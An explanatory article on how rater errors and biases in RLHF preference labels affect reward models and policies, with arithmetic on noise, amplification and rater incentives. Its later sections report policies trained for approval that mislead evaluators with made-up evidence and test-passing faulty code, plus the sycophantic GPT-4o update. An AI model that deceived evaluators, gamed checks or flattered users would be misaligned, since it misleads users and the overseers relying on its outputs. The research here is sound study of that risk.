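Averaging out random errors requires a larger dataset. It takes about 100 labels to tell a 60:40 preference from an even split, because 60% is then two standard errors above 50%. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, the split in the data becomes 55:45. This halves the distance from 50%, and because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, reaching the same confidence takes about 400 labels. In general, flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the number needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at ε = 0.2, 4 at 0.25 and 25 at 0.4.

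Developers don't collect hundreds of labels on one pair. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated how many labels a developer would need to estimate the vote share on a single pair to within ten points. Pairs that split raters between 70:30 and 50:50 would need 28 to 97 labels, depending on the split and the confidence required, a workload they call unacceptable. The averaging therefore has to come from a small panel of raters or from other pairs.

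### Averaging over raters and over pairs

A small panel helps a good deal if its members make their mistakes independently. Suppose that each rater is right 75% of the time. A majority of five is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90

Three raters give 84% and nine give 95%. Most of the improvement comes from the first few extra raters, but even using three triples the cost of labeling each pair.

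Most developers instead rely on the reward model to average over similar pairs. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) illustrates the advantage with a toy example in which raters compare every pair among K answers. A model with one score per answer can estimate each score from all K − 1 comparisons involving that answer. A more flexible model that estimates each pair separately has only that pair's labels, and the upper bound on its errors is roughly √K times as large. The √K factor compares worst-case guarantees and assumes that a single score per answer correctly describes the raters' preferences.

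Random label flips can make a reward model rank answers in the wrong order if raters compare only some of the pairs. Suppose four answers have true scores of 0, 2, 4 and 5, and 20% of labels flip. Raters compare the best answer only with the worst. It would win 99% of the time without flips but wins 80% with them, so the reward model estimates its lead at 1.4 points instead of 5. Raters compare the second-best answer only with the third-best, and they also compare the third-best with the worst. The better answer wins 73% of the time in each of these two pairs, which gives two estimated leads of about 1 point each. The reward model therefore places the second-best answer 2.0 points above the worst, ahead of the best answer at 1.4.

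This happens because flips cap every win rate at 80%, so a very strong preference looks much like a moderately strong one. More labels on the same three pairs would not help, but comparing the top two answers directly would. The problem also disappears if all pairs are equally likely to be compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model then ranks answers by their average chance of winning. Random flips pull all of these averages towards 50% in the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. Another remedy is a loss function that accounts for flips, like the one Christiano and colleagues used.

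### Errors that favour the same answer

A few careless raters who always click on the longer answer can reverse a close vote, as an earlier example showed, and the share needed is easy to work out. Suppose that considered judgement favours A over B 60% of the time, but a share s of ratings simply goes to the longer answer, B. A receives votes only from the remaining raters, so its share is

0.6 × (1 − s)

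This falls below one half when s exceeds one sixth. For any considered preference P above one half, the majority reverses when s exceeds 1 − 1/(2P).

| Considered preference for A | If 20% of labels flip at random | If 20% of ratings go to the longer B | Share of such ratings that reverses the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 44% | 9% |
| 60% | 56% | 48% | 17% |
| 75% | 65% | 60% | 33% |
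| 90% | 74% | 72% | 44% |

The two kinds of error do about the same damage when one response is obviously better than the other, but very different damage when the two are close in quality.

Once the majority has reversed, collecting more labels makes the wrong response more likely to win. If s is 0.25, A's share is 45%. B then wins the majority 59% of the time with five labels, about 82% with 100, and 99.9% with 1,000. A developer who saw such a stable majority might reasonably mistake it for a well-established preference.

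The bias is harder to notice because the longer answer is sometimes the better one. Suppose the better answer is longer in half of all pairs and shorter in the other half. Considered judgement favours the better answer 60% of the time in both cases, and a quarter of ratings still go to the longer answer regardless of quality. The better answer then gets 70% of the votes when it is longer and 45% when it is shorter. Over the whole dataset it wins 57.5% of the time, the same rate as if 12.5% of labels had flipped at random.

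An auditor who only counted mistakes would therefore take them for mild, harmless noise. But a reward model that can tell quality from length would fit these votes by giving the better answer a bonus of 0.32 points and the longer answer a bonus of 0.52, so it would learn to value length more than quality. To catch this, the auditor would have to count mistakes separately for pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter.

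### Raters who make the same mistakes

The majority of five was right 90% of the time only because the raters made their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that on one pair in ten all of them miss the same error, while on the other pairs they err independently and each is right five times out of six. Each rater is still right 75% of the time overall, but the majority of five is now right 87% of the time. Adding raters can't raise that above 90%, because every new rater makes the same mistake on the same tenth of the pairs, so the panel votes unanimously for the wrong answer on them.

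Statisticians describe such overlap with an effective number of raters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of raters and ρ is the correlation between two raters' errors. At ρ = 0 every rater counts in full, and at ρ = 1 any number of raters counts as one. In the example ρ is one third, so five raters count as 2.1 and a hundred count as 2.9. The limit is 1/ρ, or 3, however many people the developer hires.

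The most direct measurements of how well rating errors average out come from AI judges, which researchers can test cheaply on questions with known answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten repeated ratings by the same model carried as much information as one to two independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

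Different models' errors overlap less, but still a great deal. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. On the main dataset, their effective number of votes was 2.2. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas a majority of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

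Kohli also gives an effective number for human annotators, between 4.0 and 5.8 depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This suggests that people's errors overlap less. But the study treated the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer, so it can't detect errors that most of them share, which do the most harm to a reward model.

The effective number measures how precise an average is. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it doesn't show how often a majority is right. They found that ten AI judges had an effective number of about 3.5, but warn that 3.5 independent judges could not replace the ten. When errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

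Working for the same supplier, on the same schedule and with the same material, might lead human raters to make correlated errors. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stress and repeated exposure to distressing material change what raters reward. They suggest that strained raters may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation over ones that move on to practical help.

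The proposal separates a shift in the raters' average preference from a loss of precision in estimating it. Suppose 20% of labels come from raters in this state, and that it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. The overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points (0.20 × 0.15), so an even split becomes 53:47. This happens even if the raters' errors are independent. Correlation between errors reduces only the precision of the estimate. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, each group provides as much information as about 9.6 independent raters, and the whole workforce as much as about 48.

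All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and that most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who see far more violent and abusive material than someone comparing two answers about tax. They call their idea a hypothesis and say it would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions. Testing its most direct prediction, that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure, requires records that only developers and their suppliers have.

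A shared time limit can also lead raters to make the same errors. This cause is more mundane and probably more common, but no one seems to have measured how much overlap it produces either.

### How many flipped labels can a reward model tolerate?

The arithmetic implies that random flips should lower a reward model's confidence long before they change its rankings. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in randomly selected pairs from four public datasets. They trained reward models on four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. As the share of flips rose, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 but did not reverse. The models had been overconfident, so this also improved their calibration, bringing the predictions closer to actual success rates.

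Shen and colleagues found that with 30% of labels flipped, models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and 14 of the 16 results stayed above 88%. These figures are less reassuring than their conclusion that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped. Keeping 79%, the worst result, can leave a model barely better than guessing, which gets half of all pairs right. For example, a model whose best accuracy was 67% would fall to 53%.

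Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got similar results on newer data in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 labels, which run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), after replacing some of the labels with random values. They report that with 25% replaced, the model did as well as one trained on the original labels, and that with 50% replaced, it still learned something useful. Replacing 25% of labels is a milder test than flipping 25%, because a random value on a seven-point scale reverses the direction of a preference only about three times in seven. It therefore flips about 11% of the labels.

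Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic noise, shifting labels one level up or down at random. Scores barely changed even when they shifted every label. Those random shifts cancel out, so the result doesn't show how a bias shared by all raters would affect scores.

Training tolerates fewer flipped preferences when the chance of a flip depends on the answers being compared. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated such flips and found that every standard training method it tested lost accuracy sharply as the share of flipped preferences rose. Methods designed to resist noise lost less.

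### What accuracy fails to show

Wu ran the most detailed of these corruption experiments on Anthropic's early dataset, swapping 10% to 50% of 160,800 labels. The reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), were small by current standards. Wu tracked accuracy on 8,552 test pairs and the average margin, which is how far the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one.

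Flipping about 16% of labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and flipping about 33% halved it for Gemma. Accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%, and didn't reach chance until 50%.

The shrinking margin that Wu presents as hidden damage is mostly what a correctly fitted Bradley-Terry model should show. If 25% of labels flip, the margin should halve on a close pair and shrink by more than half on a lopsided one. A smaller margin is harmless if the order is right, though it makes the penalty for drift weigh more heavily during the policy's training. Halving every margin has the same effect as doubling β, the coefficient on that penalty, so a developer can compensate by lowering β.

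The small loss of accuracy is the more misleading number, because the test labels contain errors too. Wu estimates the existing error rate at 10–15%, citing the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. That estimate looks low, because if both groups were equally accurate, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong on about a quarter of pairs. A perfect reward model would then score only about 75% on the test, and any true loss of accuracy would appear half as large, so the measured drop of 4.5 points would correspond to a true drop of about 9.

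Wu also found that the model trained with 10% of labels flipped disagreed with the clean model on 11% of test pairs, though its accuracy was less than a point lower. It must have offset many of its new mistakes by getting other pairs right that the clean model got wrong. Any two training runs disagree on some pairs, so the flips may not explain all of these disagreements. Statistical comparison with a clean model can reliably reveal the corruption once 20% of labels are flipped, but a developer with flawed labels has no clean model.

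Scores correlated more strongly with answer length as the labels got worse. The correlation was 0.16 in the clean model and 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. With 50% flipped, the labels contained no information, yet the model still tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39, although the differences in score were tiny. Random flips may still be slightly less neutral in a real network than in the formula, because a simple cue such as length can keep affecting scores after the noise has obscured subtler signs of quality.

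### Flips on close pairs

In a further experiment, Wu chose which 30% of labels to flip. Flipping the labels of the pairs with the largest margins preserved most of the signal, while flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. After the small-margin flips, DeBERTa's rankings disagreed with the clean model's on 40% of test pairs, close to the 44% seen when half of all labels were flipped at random.

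The labels on close pairs are the least reliable, which is a problem if these pairs matter this much. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from the same dataset twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original human label 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the largest score gaps, but less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest gaps.

Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. This is plausible for correct labels, which move the scores more when the model rates the two responses similarly. It is less convincing for flipped labels, because a flipped label on a clear pair contradicts the model's prediction more strongly and so moves the scores more than one on a close pair.

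*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports the opposite result. Flipping the labels on the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference improved the reward model. Both findings could be right if many of those labels were wrong to begin with and flipping corrected them. It will remain unclear how much damage errors on close pairs do until someone runs both tests on the same data.

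Wu's experiment also introduces more error than ordinary hesitation would. A rater who can't decide and guesses will get half of the close pairs right, whereas Wu reversed all of them. This makes the experiment closer to a test of a shared bias that determines raters' choices whenever the answers are similar. By the earlier arithmetic, these are the pairs where the fewest raters need to share such a bias for the reward model to learn it.

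### Choosing the best of many answers

Finally, Wu tested whether corrupted reward models select worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Wu then used best-of-N selection, taking each reward model's highest-scoring answer from the first N and doubling N from 1 to 64. The clean reward model scored the selected answers.

Selecting answers with the clean model raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and reached zero at 50%, where the reward model did no better than picking an answer at random. That was inevitable, because labels carry no information about quality when half of them are flipped. The decline in between is more informative, but the clean model was one of the models being tested and also scored the results. The test therefore measures how far the other models' choices departed from the clean model's, and the clean model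 had learned from the same imperfect labels.

Every corrupted model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew. The scores had to rise because the highest of 64 scores will nearly always beat the highest of two, even if the scores are random. A developer who watched only the reward model's score would see steady improvement whether or not the answers were getting better.

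## Does training against the reward model make the errors larger?

Training can turn a slight mistake in the reward model into something the policy does almost every time. If raters favour the worse of two answers by 55 votes to 45, a policy trained hard on their labels may write the worse one 98 times out of 100. Training strengthens correct preferences in the same way, so the harm depends on which errors the reward model has learned and on what else the policy could write.

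### From a small gap to a near-certainty

Training maximises the score minus the drift penalty, R = r − β · log(π / π₀). Suppose that it can set the probability of every answer freely. At the optimum, R must be the same for all of them. If R were higher for B than for A, moving some probability from A to B would raise the average, until the growing penalty on B cancelled its advantage. Setting the two values of R equal and rearranging gives

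π(B) / π(A) = π₀(B) / π₀(A) × e^(Δr/β)

where Δr is B's score minus A's. Training multiplies the starting odds by an exponential of the score gap.

In the earlier example of raters who favoured length, the worse but longer answer, B, won 55% of the votes and so led by 0.2 points. With β at 0.05, the multiplier is e⁴, or about 55.

| Penalty strength β | Multiplier | B's share if it started at 50% | B's share if it started at 10% |
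|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

At β = 1, a policy that began with an even split reproduces the raters' vote. At any smaller β, it favors the majority's answer by more than the raters did. Real training stops before the optimum and updates a network that can't adjust each answer separately, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

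The example also overstates the harm, because a policy can usually write more than two answers. The reward model gave 0.32 points for quality and 0.52 for length. If the starting model wrote all four combinations of good or bad and long or short equally often, then at β = 0.05 over 99% of the trained policy's answers would be both good and long. Users would read more, but they would get better answers than before. The bias does more damage when no answer can satisfy both it and considered judgement, as when a user states a false belief and the policy can't both agree and be right.

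### Agreeing with users who are wrong

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that training makes a policy agree with such users more often exactly when, among the answers the starting model would write, those that agree have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than those that correct the user. Here r is the reward model's score, and a larger β means gentler training. When β is large, the condition amounts to comparing average scores, but when β is small, a few very high scores can outweigh all the others.

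Suppose that half of the starting model's answers correct the user and score 0, and the other half agree with the user. Of the answers that agree, 99% score −0.1 and 1% score 0.5. With β at 1, agreement falls from 50% to 48%. With β at 0.05, it rises above 99%, because the policy has moved almost entirely to the rare answers that score 0.5. A developer who saw agreement fall at a high β could not conclude that training at a lower β would be safe.

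Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to the labels. For each pair of one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, they take the log-odds that a rater chooses the agreeing one, then average over pairs. If this average is positive, the reward model will favour agreement on average, provided it is trained on unlimited labels and the Bradley-Terry model fits.

Agreeing answers can win most of the votes even when the average log-odds are against them. If they win 60% of the votes on nine pairs and 1% on a tenth, they win 54% overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09, because the one flagrant case that nearly every rater catches outweighs the nine mild ones. Random labelling errors can reverse this result, even though they favour neither side. If 10% of labels flip, the 60% becomes 58% but the 1% becomes 11%, and the average rises to +0.08, which favours agreement.

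To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of N answers, increasing N made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the user on those prompts and less likely to on the others.

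That result is close to guaranteed, since selecting answers by score favours whatever the reward model scores highly. The researchers had measured the lean on a different model's answers, so the result also shows that the lean carried over between models, which is more informative. But they did not examine the labels used to train these reward models. A reward model may score a false answer higher because it lacks the relevant knowledge, even if no rater rewarded agreement, so the 30–40% figure does not measure rater bias.

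Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as Anthropic's early crowdworkers did, because that person may share the false belief. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that would stop training from increasing agreement. Applying this penalty would require a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

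### Overoptimisation

Training can also go wrong when the labels contain no errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which always chose the answer it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these choices, then optimised policies against those smaller models. Because the gold model could score every new answer, they could track quality throughout optimisation, which would have been very expensive with human raters.

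The smaller models' scores kept climbing. The gold score rose at first, then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation. When the researchers picked the best of n answers, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d · (a − b · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning the curve had a different shape but also peaked and declined.

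More labels and larger reward models gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely improved on chance. The KL penalty mostly worked like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Random errors in the scores don't easily explain the decline. Suppose that each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then quality keeps rising with the score, on average by half as much. For quality to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, such as being largest on unusual answers that the policy reaches only after heavy optimisation.

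Gao and colleagues used a gold model trained on labels from InstructGPT's raters. If those raters favoured long answers too much, the gold model probably did too, and a policy that drifted towards longer answers would have appeared to improve. The experiment measures error relative to what the labels imply, and any gap between the labels and considered judgement is additional to that error.

Training the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar curve fits the results of these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

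A recent follow-up asks how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Once K reaches about log M, further drift brings no reliable gain, and more labels help only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 40%.

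They tested the part about labels over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. The best gains followed the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well and occasionally better. The trend held when noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. Those flips were random and mostly affected close pairs, so more data could average them out.

Aouad and colleagues did not test a bias that all raters share, and they leave human preferences to future work. If the labels are biased, following the paper's advice could make the errors larger, because more labels would appear to justify a larger K. In practice, a larger K means a weaker penalty, which multiplies the bias.

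### Do trained policies mislead human evaluators?

These experiments used AI models in place of human raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead had people judge a policy's answers from before and after training, on tasks with known correct answers.

In one task, the policy answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, far less time than it takes to read the passage. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. A fully confident verdict earned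 them $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong.

For the reading questions, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model built for this task from untimed human judgements. They trained another against a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two easy tests. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests.

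| What the policy was trained on | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Evaluators did worse than chance when judging the policy trained with the task-specific reward model. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs.

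The trained policies' mistakes were harder to detect. On the reading questions, the starting model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, whereas the trained policy's arguments were consistent and used more convincing made-up evidence. The trained policy's faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

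If this happens in ordinary RLHF, the errors could compound. Developers often collect new labels on the current policy's answers, and raters would make more mistakes on those than they did in the first round.

### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on this work but noticed that their trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR blog track, 2026) describes what they found in the code.

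The training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. The researchers checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, which rated 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward models did not see the passage, so they could only judge how convincing an argument sounded. The policy could therefore raise its score by sounding convincing, but it could not learn to answer correctly. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

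Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, the one that used reading questions and the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the earlier pattern of accuracy falling as the score rose did not reappear.

Chandna and colleagues then removed the passage again while keeping their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the harmful pattern was still absent. They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing passage, but this result suggests that the newer model or the new prompting also mattered. The run does show that the policy needed the passage to learn to answer correctly.

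Chandna and colleagues report that the original authors replied that the limited information was an intrinsic part of the design, because real evaluation is limited in the same way. The first author added that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help checking arguments, and that the original paper mentioned neither limitation.

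The reply is somewhat convincing for the reward model, since a rater with three minutes has not read the passage either. It is much weaker for the policy, because a developer who wants correct answers would not knowingly train the policy on questions it has no means of answering.

The faults were in how the policies were trained, so the evaluators' measured errors are still real. It is unclear whether normal training would produce policies that mislead people this much. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or correct the other two experiments. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

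### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case from a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI has not published a test that separates the effects of these changes.

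The amplification formula shows how a modest extra signal could have such a visible effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.1 points above a flattering one. If β is 0.05 and the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, it flatters 12% of the time after training. If the clicks add 0.2 points to the flattering answer, that rises to 88%.

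Thumbs-up data differs from paid ratings because users judge replies to their own questions, without instructions, and only when they feel like it. A paid rater usually compares two answers, often to someone else's question, and follows guidelines that may warn against flattery. OpenAI does not say what its primary signal consisted of. If it included paid ratings, they may have helped hold the flattery back. The episode, though strong evidence about optimising for users' approval, is therefore weak evidence about paid raters.

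OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the new signal, because users who enjoy being flattered will approve of a flattering model in a trial just as they did in the training data. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response.

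In theory, strong optimisation magnifies whatever the reward model favours, and experiments with AI raters show that such optimisation can reduce quality even when the labels are perfect. The human evidence is less direct, because Wen's policies learned under unusual conditions and GPT-4o learned partly from users' clicks. No study described here traces a measured bias in paid raters' labels through a reward model to a policy's answers. There is therefore good reason to expect ordinary RLHF to amplify such biases, but the size of the effect is unknown.

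## Do more time, better pay or expert raters give better labels?

Training can magnify a bias that raters share, so developers have good reason to improve labels before a reward model learns from them. They can pay more, tie pay to quality, allow more time, write clearer guidelines or hire experts. Researchers have measured the effects of pay more carefully than the effects of the other changes, but mostly on tasks such as proofreading, where the employer knows the right answer.

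### Higher pay

Mason and Watts (2009) paid people online to put jumbled traffic-camera pictures in order. The camera took the pictures two seconds apart, so they were hard to order when traffic was slow (Penn Gazette, *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*). Better-paid workers completed more tasks but did them no better. They also thought their work was worth more, so the extra pay seems to have raised their idea of a fair wage without making them try harder.

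Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found instead that higher pay improved proofreading. They paid 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a base fee of 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. Workers who were promised an extra dollar, with no conditions, found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those who were not.

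Fear of not getting paid may explain the difference. Requesters on Mechanical Turk can reject work and withhold the fee. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed the fee to anyone who found a single mistake, workers on flat pay found 1.3 to 1.5 fewer mistakes. A higher fee gives workers more to lose, so they try harder if they are unsure what standard they have to meet. The researchers suggest that in earlier studies the task was easy or the instructions had already made the standard clear.

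Tripling the pay therefore led to 1.3 fewer mistakes in 20, a useful but small improvement. The workers had accepted the task before they learned of the extra dollar, so the experiment doesn't measure a likely benefit of advertising higher pay, which may attract better raters and keep them longer.

### Pay tied to quality

Ho and colleagues offered other workers the extra dollar only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that their fellow workers had found. These workers also found 1.3 more mistakes than those without a bonus, but cost 97 cents each on average instead of $1.50. A threshold of 25% worked about as well, while one of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up. A bonus of five cents had little or no effect.

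*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that the size of a bonus by itself made no difference to workers' performance. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus in that experiment was four times the base pay, so workers may already have been trying as hard as they could. But when the bonus changed between two similar tasks, workers did better after a rise and worse after a cut. A supplier that reduces rates halfway through a project may therefore get worse labels than one that paid the lower rate from the start.

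Paying per task can make labels worse, because it rewards speed. Mason and Watts got better work for less money by paying for a completed quota than by paying for each piece. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues found that payment per task may favour speed over accuracy, though paid workers with suitable incentives could match volunteers.

Bonuses help only if more effort produces better work. In the proofreading task, workers who spent more time found more mistakes, 0.42 for each extra minute. Ho and colleagues saw no such relationship when workers transcribed short recordings of people with heavy accents, and none of three bonus schemes improved accuracy. It was 75.4% without a bonus, which left plenty of room to improve, but the workers apparently couldn't make out the words however hard they listened.

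Extra effort may improve some parts of rating more than others. A bonus might persuade a rater to look for the error in answer B that takes four minutes to find, as it might with a spelling mistake. An error that only a tax lawyer would recognise is more like a strong accent, in that trying harder probably won't help. Ho and colleagues recommend a pilot on flat pay to see whether people who take longer do better, though slower workers may do better only because they are more conscientious. A pilot for rating would also need pairs with trusted labels.

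### Paying for a judgement nobody can check

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for effort it can't observe. Raters who click without reading finish sooner, and their labels look like anyone else's. Ho and colleagues could check their proofreaders' work because they had planted the mistakes. But a preference label may have no right answer to check against, and the developer can't judge a rater by the finished policy because training combines many people's labels.

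Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse two ways to check. The developer can compare a rater's labels with an expert's, or show the rater some pairs twice. They assume that a rater judges a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Either check then produces an agreement rate of

(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how informative the check is. When an expert does the checking, c is small if most pairs are close, because two careful people will often disagree. On three public datasets, they calculate that a developer would need 100 to 500 expert-checked pairs per rater to identify careless work with reasonable confidence, even under optimistic assumptions. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that could mean checking a few hundred of them every week. The developer could just as well pay the expert to do the labelling.

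For repeated pairs, c equals 1 − δ, where δ is the share of pairs on which even a careful rater's second answer is a coin toss. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect δ to be small and set it at 0.02 in some of their main simulations, so a fully careful rater repeats 99% of choices. But the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, which would make δ as high as 0.64 if they were careful throughout.

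The number of repeated pairs a developer needs depends heavily on δ. If δ is 0.02, someone who guesses on half of all pairs repeats 74.5% of choices, and 17 repeated pairs are enough to distinguish them from a careful rater, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. If δ is 0.64, the guesser repeats 59% of choices and the careful rater 68%, and the developer needs about 300 repeated pairs. The 68% comes from a small sample, and some of those participants may have been careless, so the true δ is probably between these two values.

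A larger problem is the assumption that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer would earn the full bonus, so paying for consistency could encourage a habit the developer wants to prevent.

### Questions with known answers

Employers can also mix in pairs whose right answer they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that these check questions should have a clear answer and look like the others, so that raters can't spot them and work carefully only on those.

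They recruited 90 people on Prolific, a platform for online studies, to choose the safer of two answers to risky requests. Each person judged nine pairs, including two checks, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both checks right. Half of the participants saw checks that looked like ordinary pairs, while the other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to pick a particular answer.

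| Type of check | Accuracy on other pairs if both checks were right | If at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Raters who passed the checks did better on the other seven pairs, so even two questions helped identify the better raters. The ordinary-looking checks appeared to do this better, but only by about four points, with 45 people in each condition. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful. The other seven pairs were also fairly clear cases, on which a reward model strongly agreed with the existing labels.

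How many checks would a developer need to tell a rater who is right 75% of the time from one who guesses? To keep the chance of either mistake at about 5%, the usual approximation is

n ≈ [1.645 × (√(0.75 × 0.25) + √(0.5 × 0.5)) / (0.75 − 0.5)]² ≈ 38

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations beyond which 5% of a bell curve lies. Exact calculations give much the same answer.

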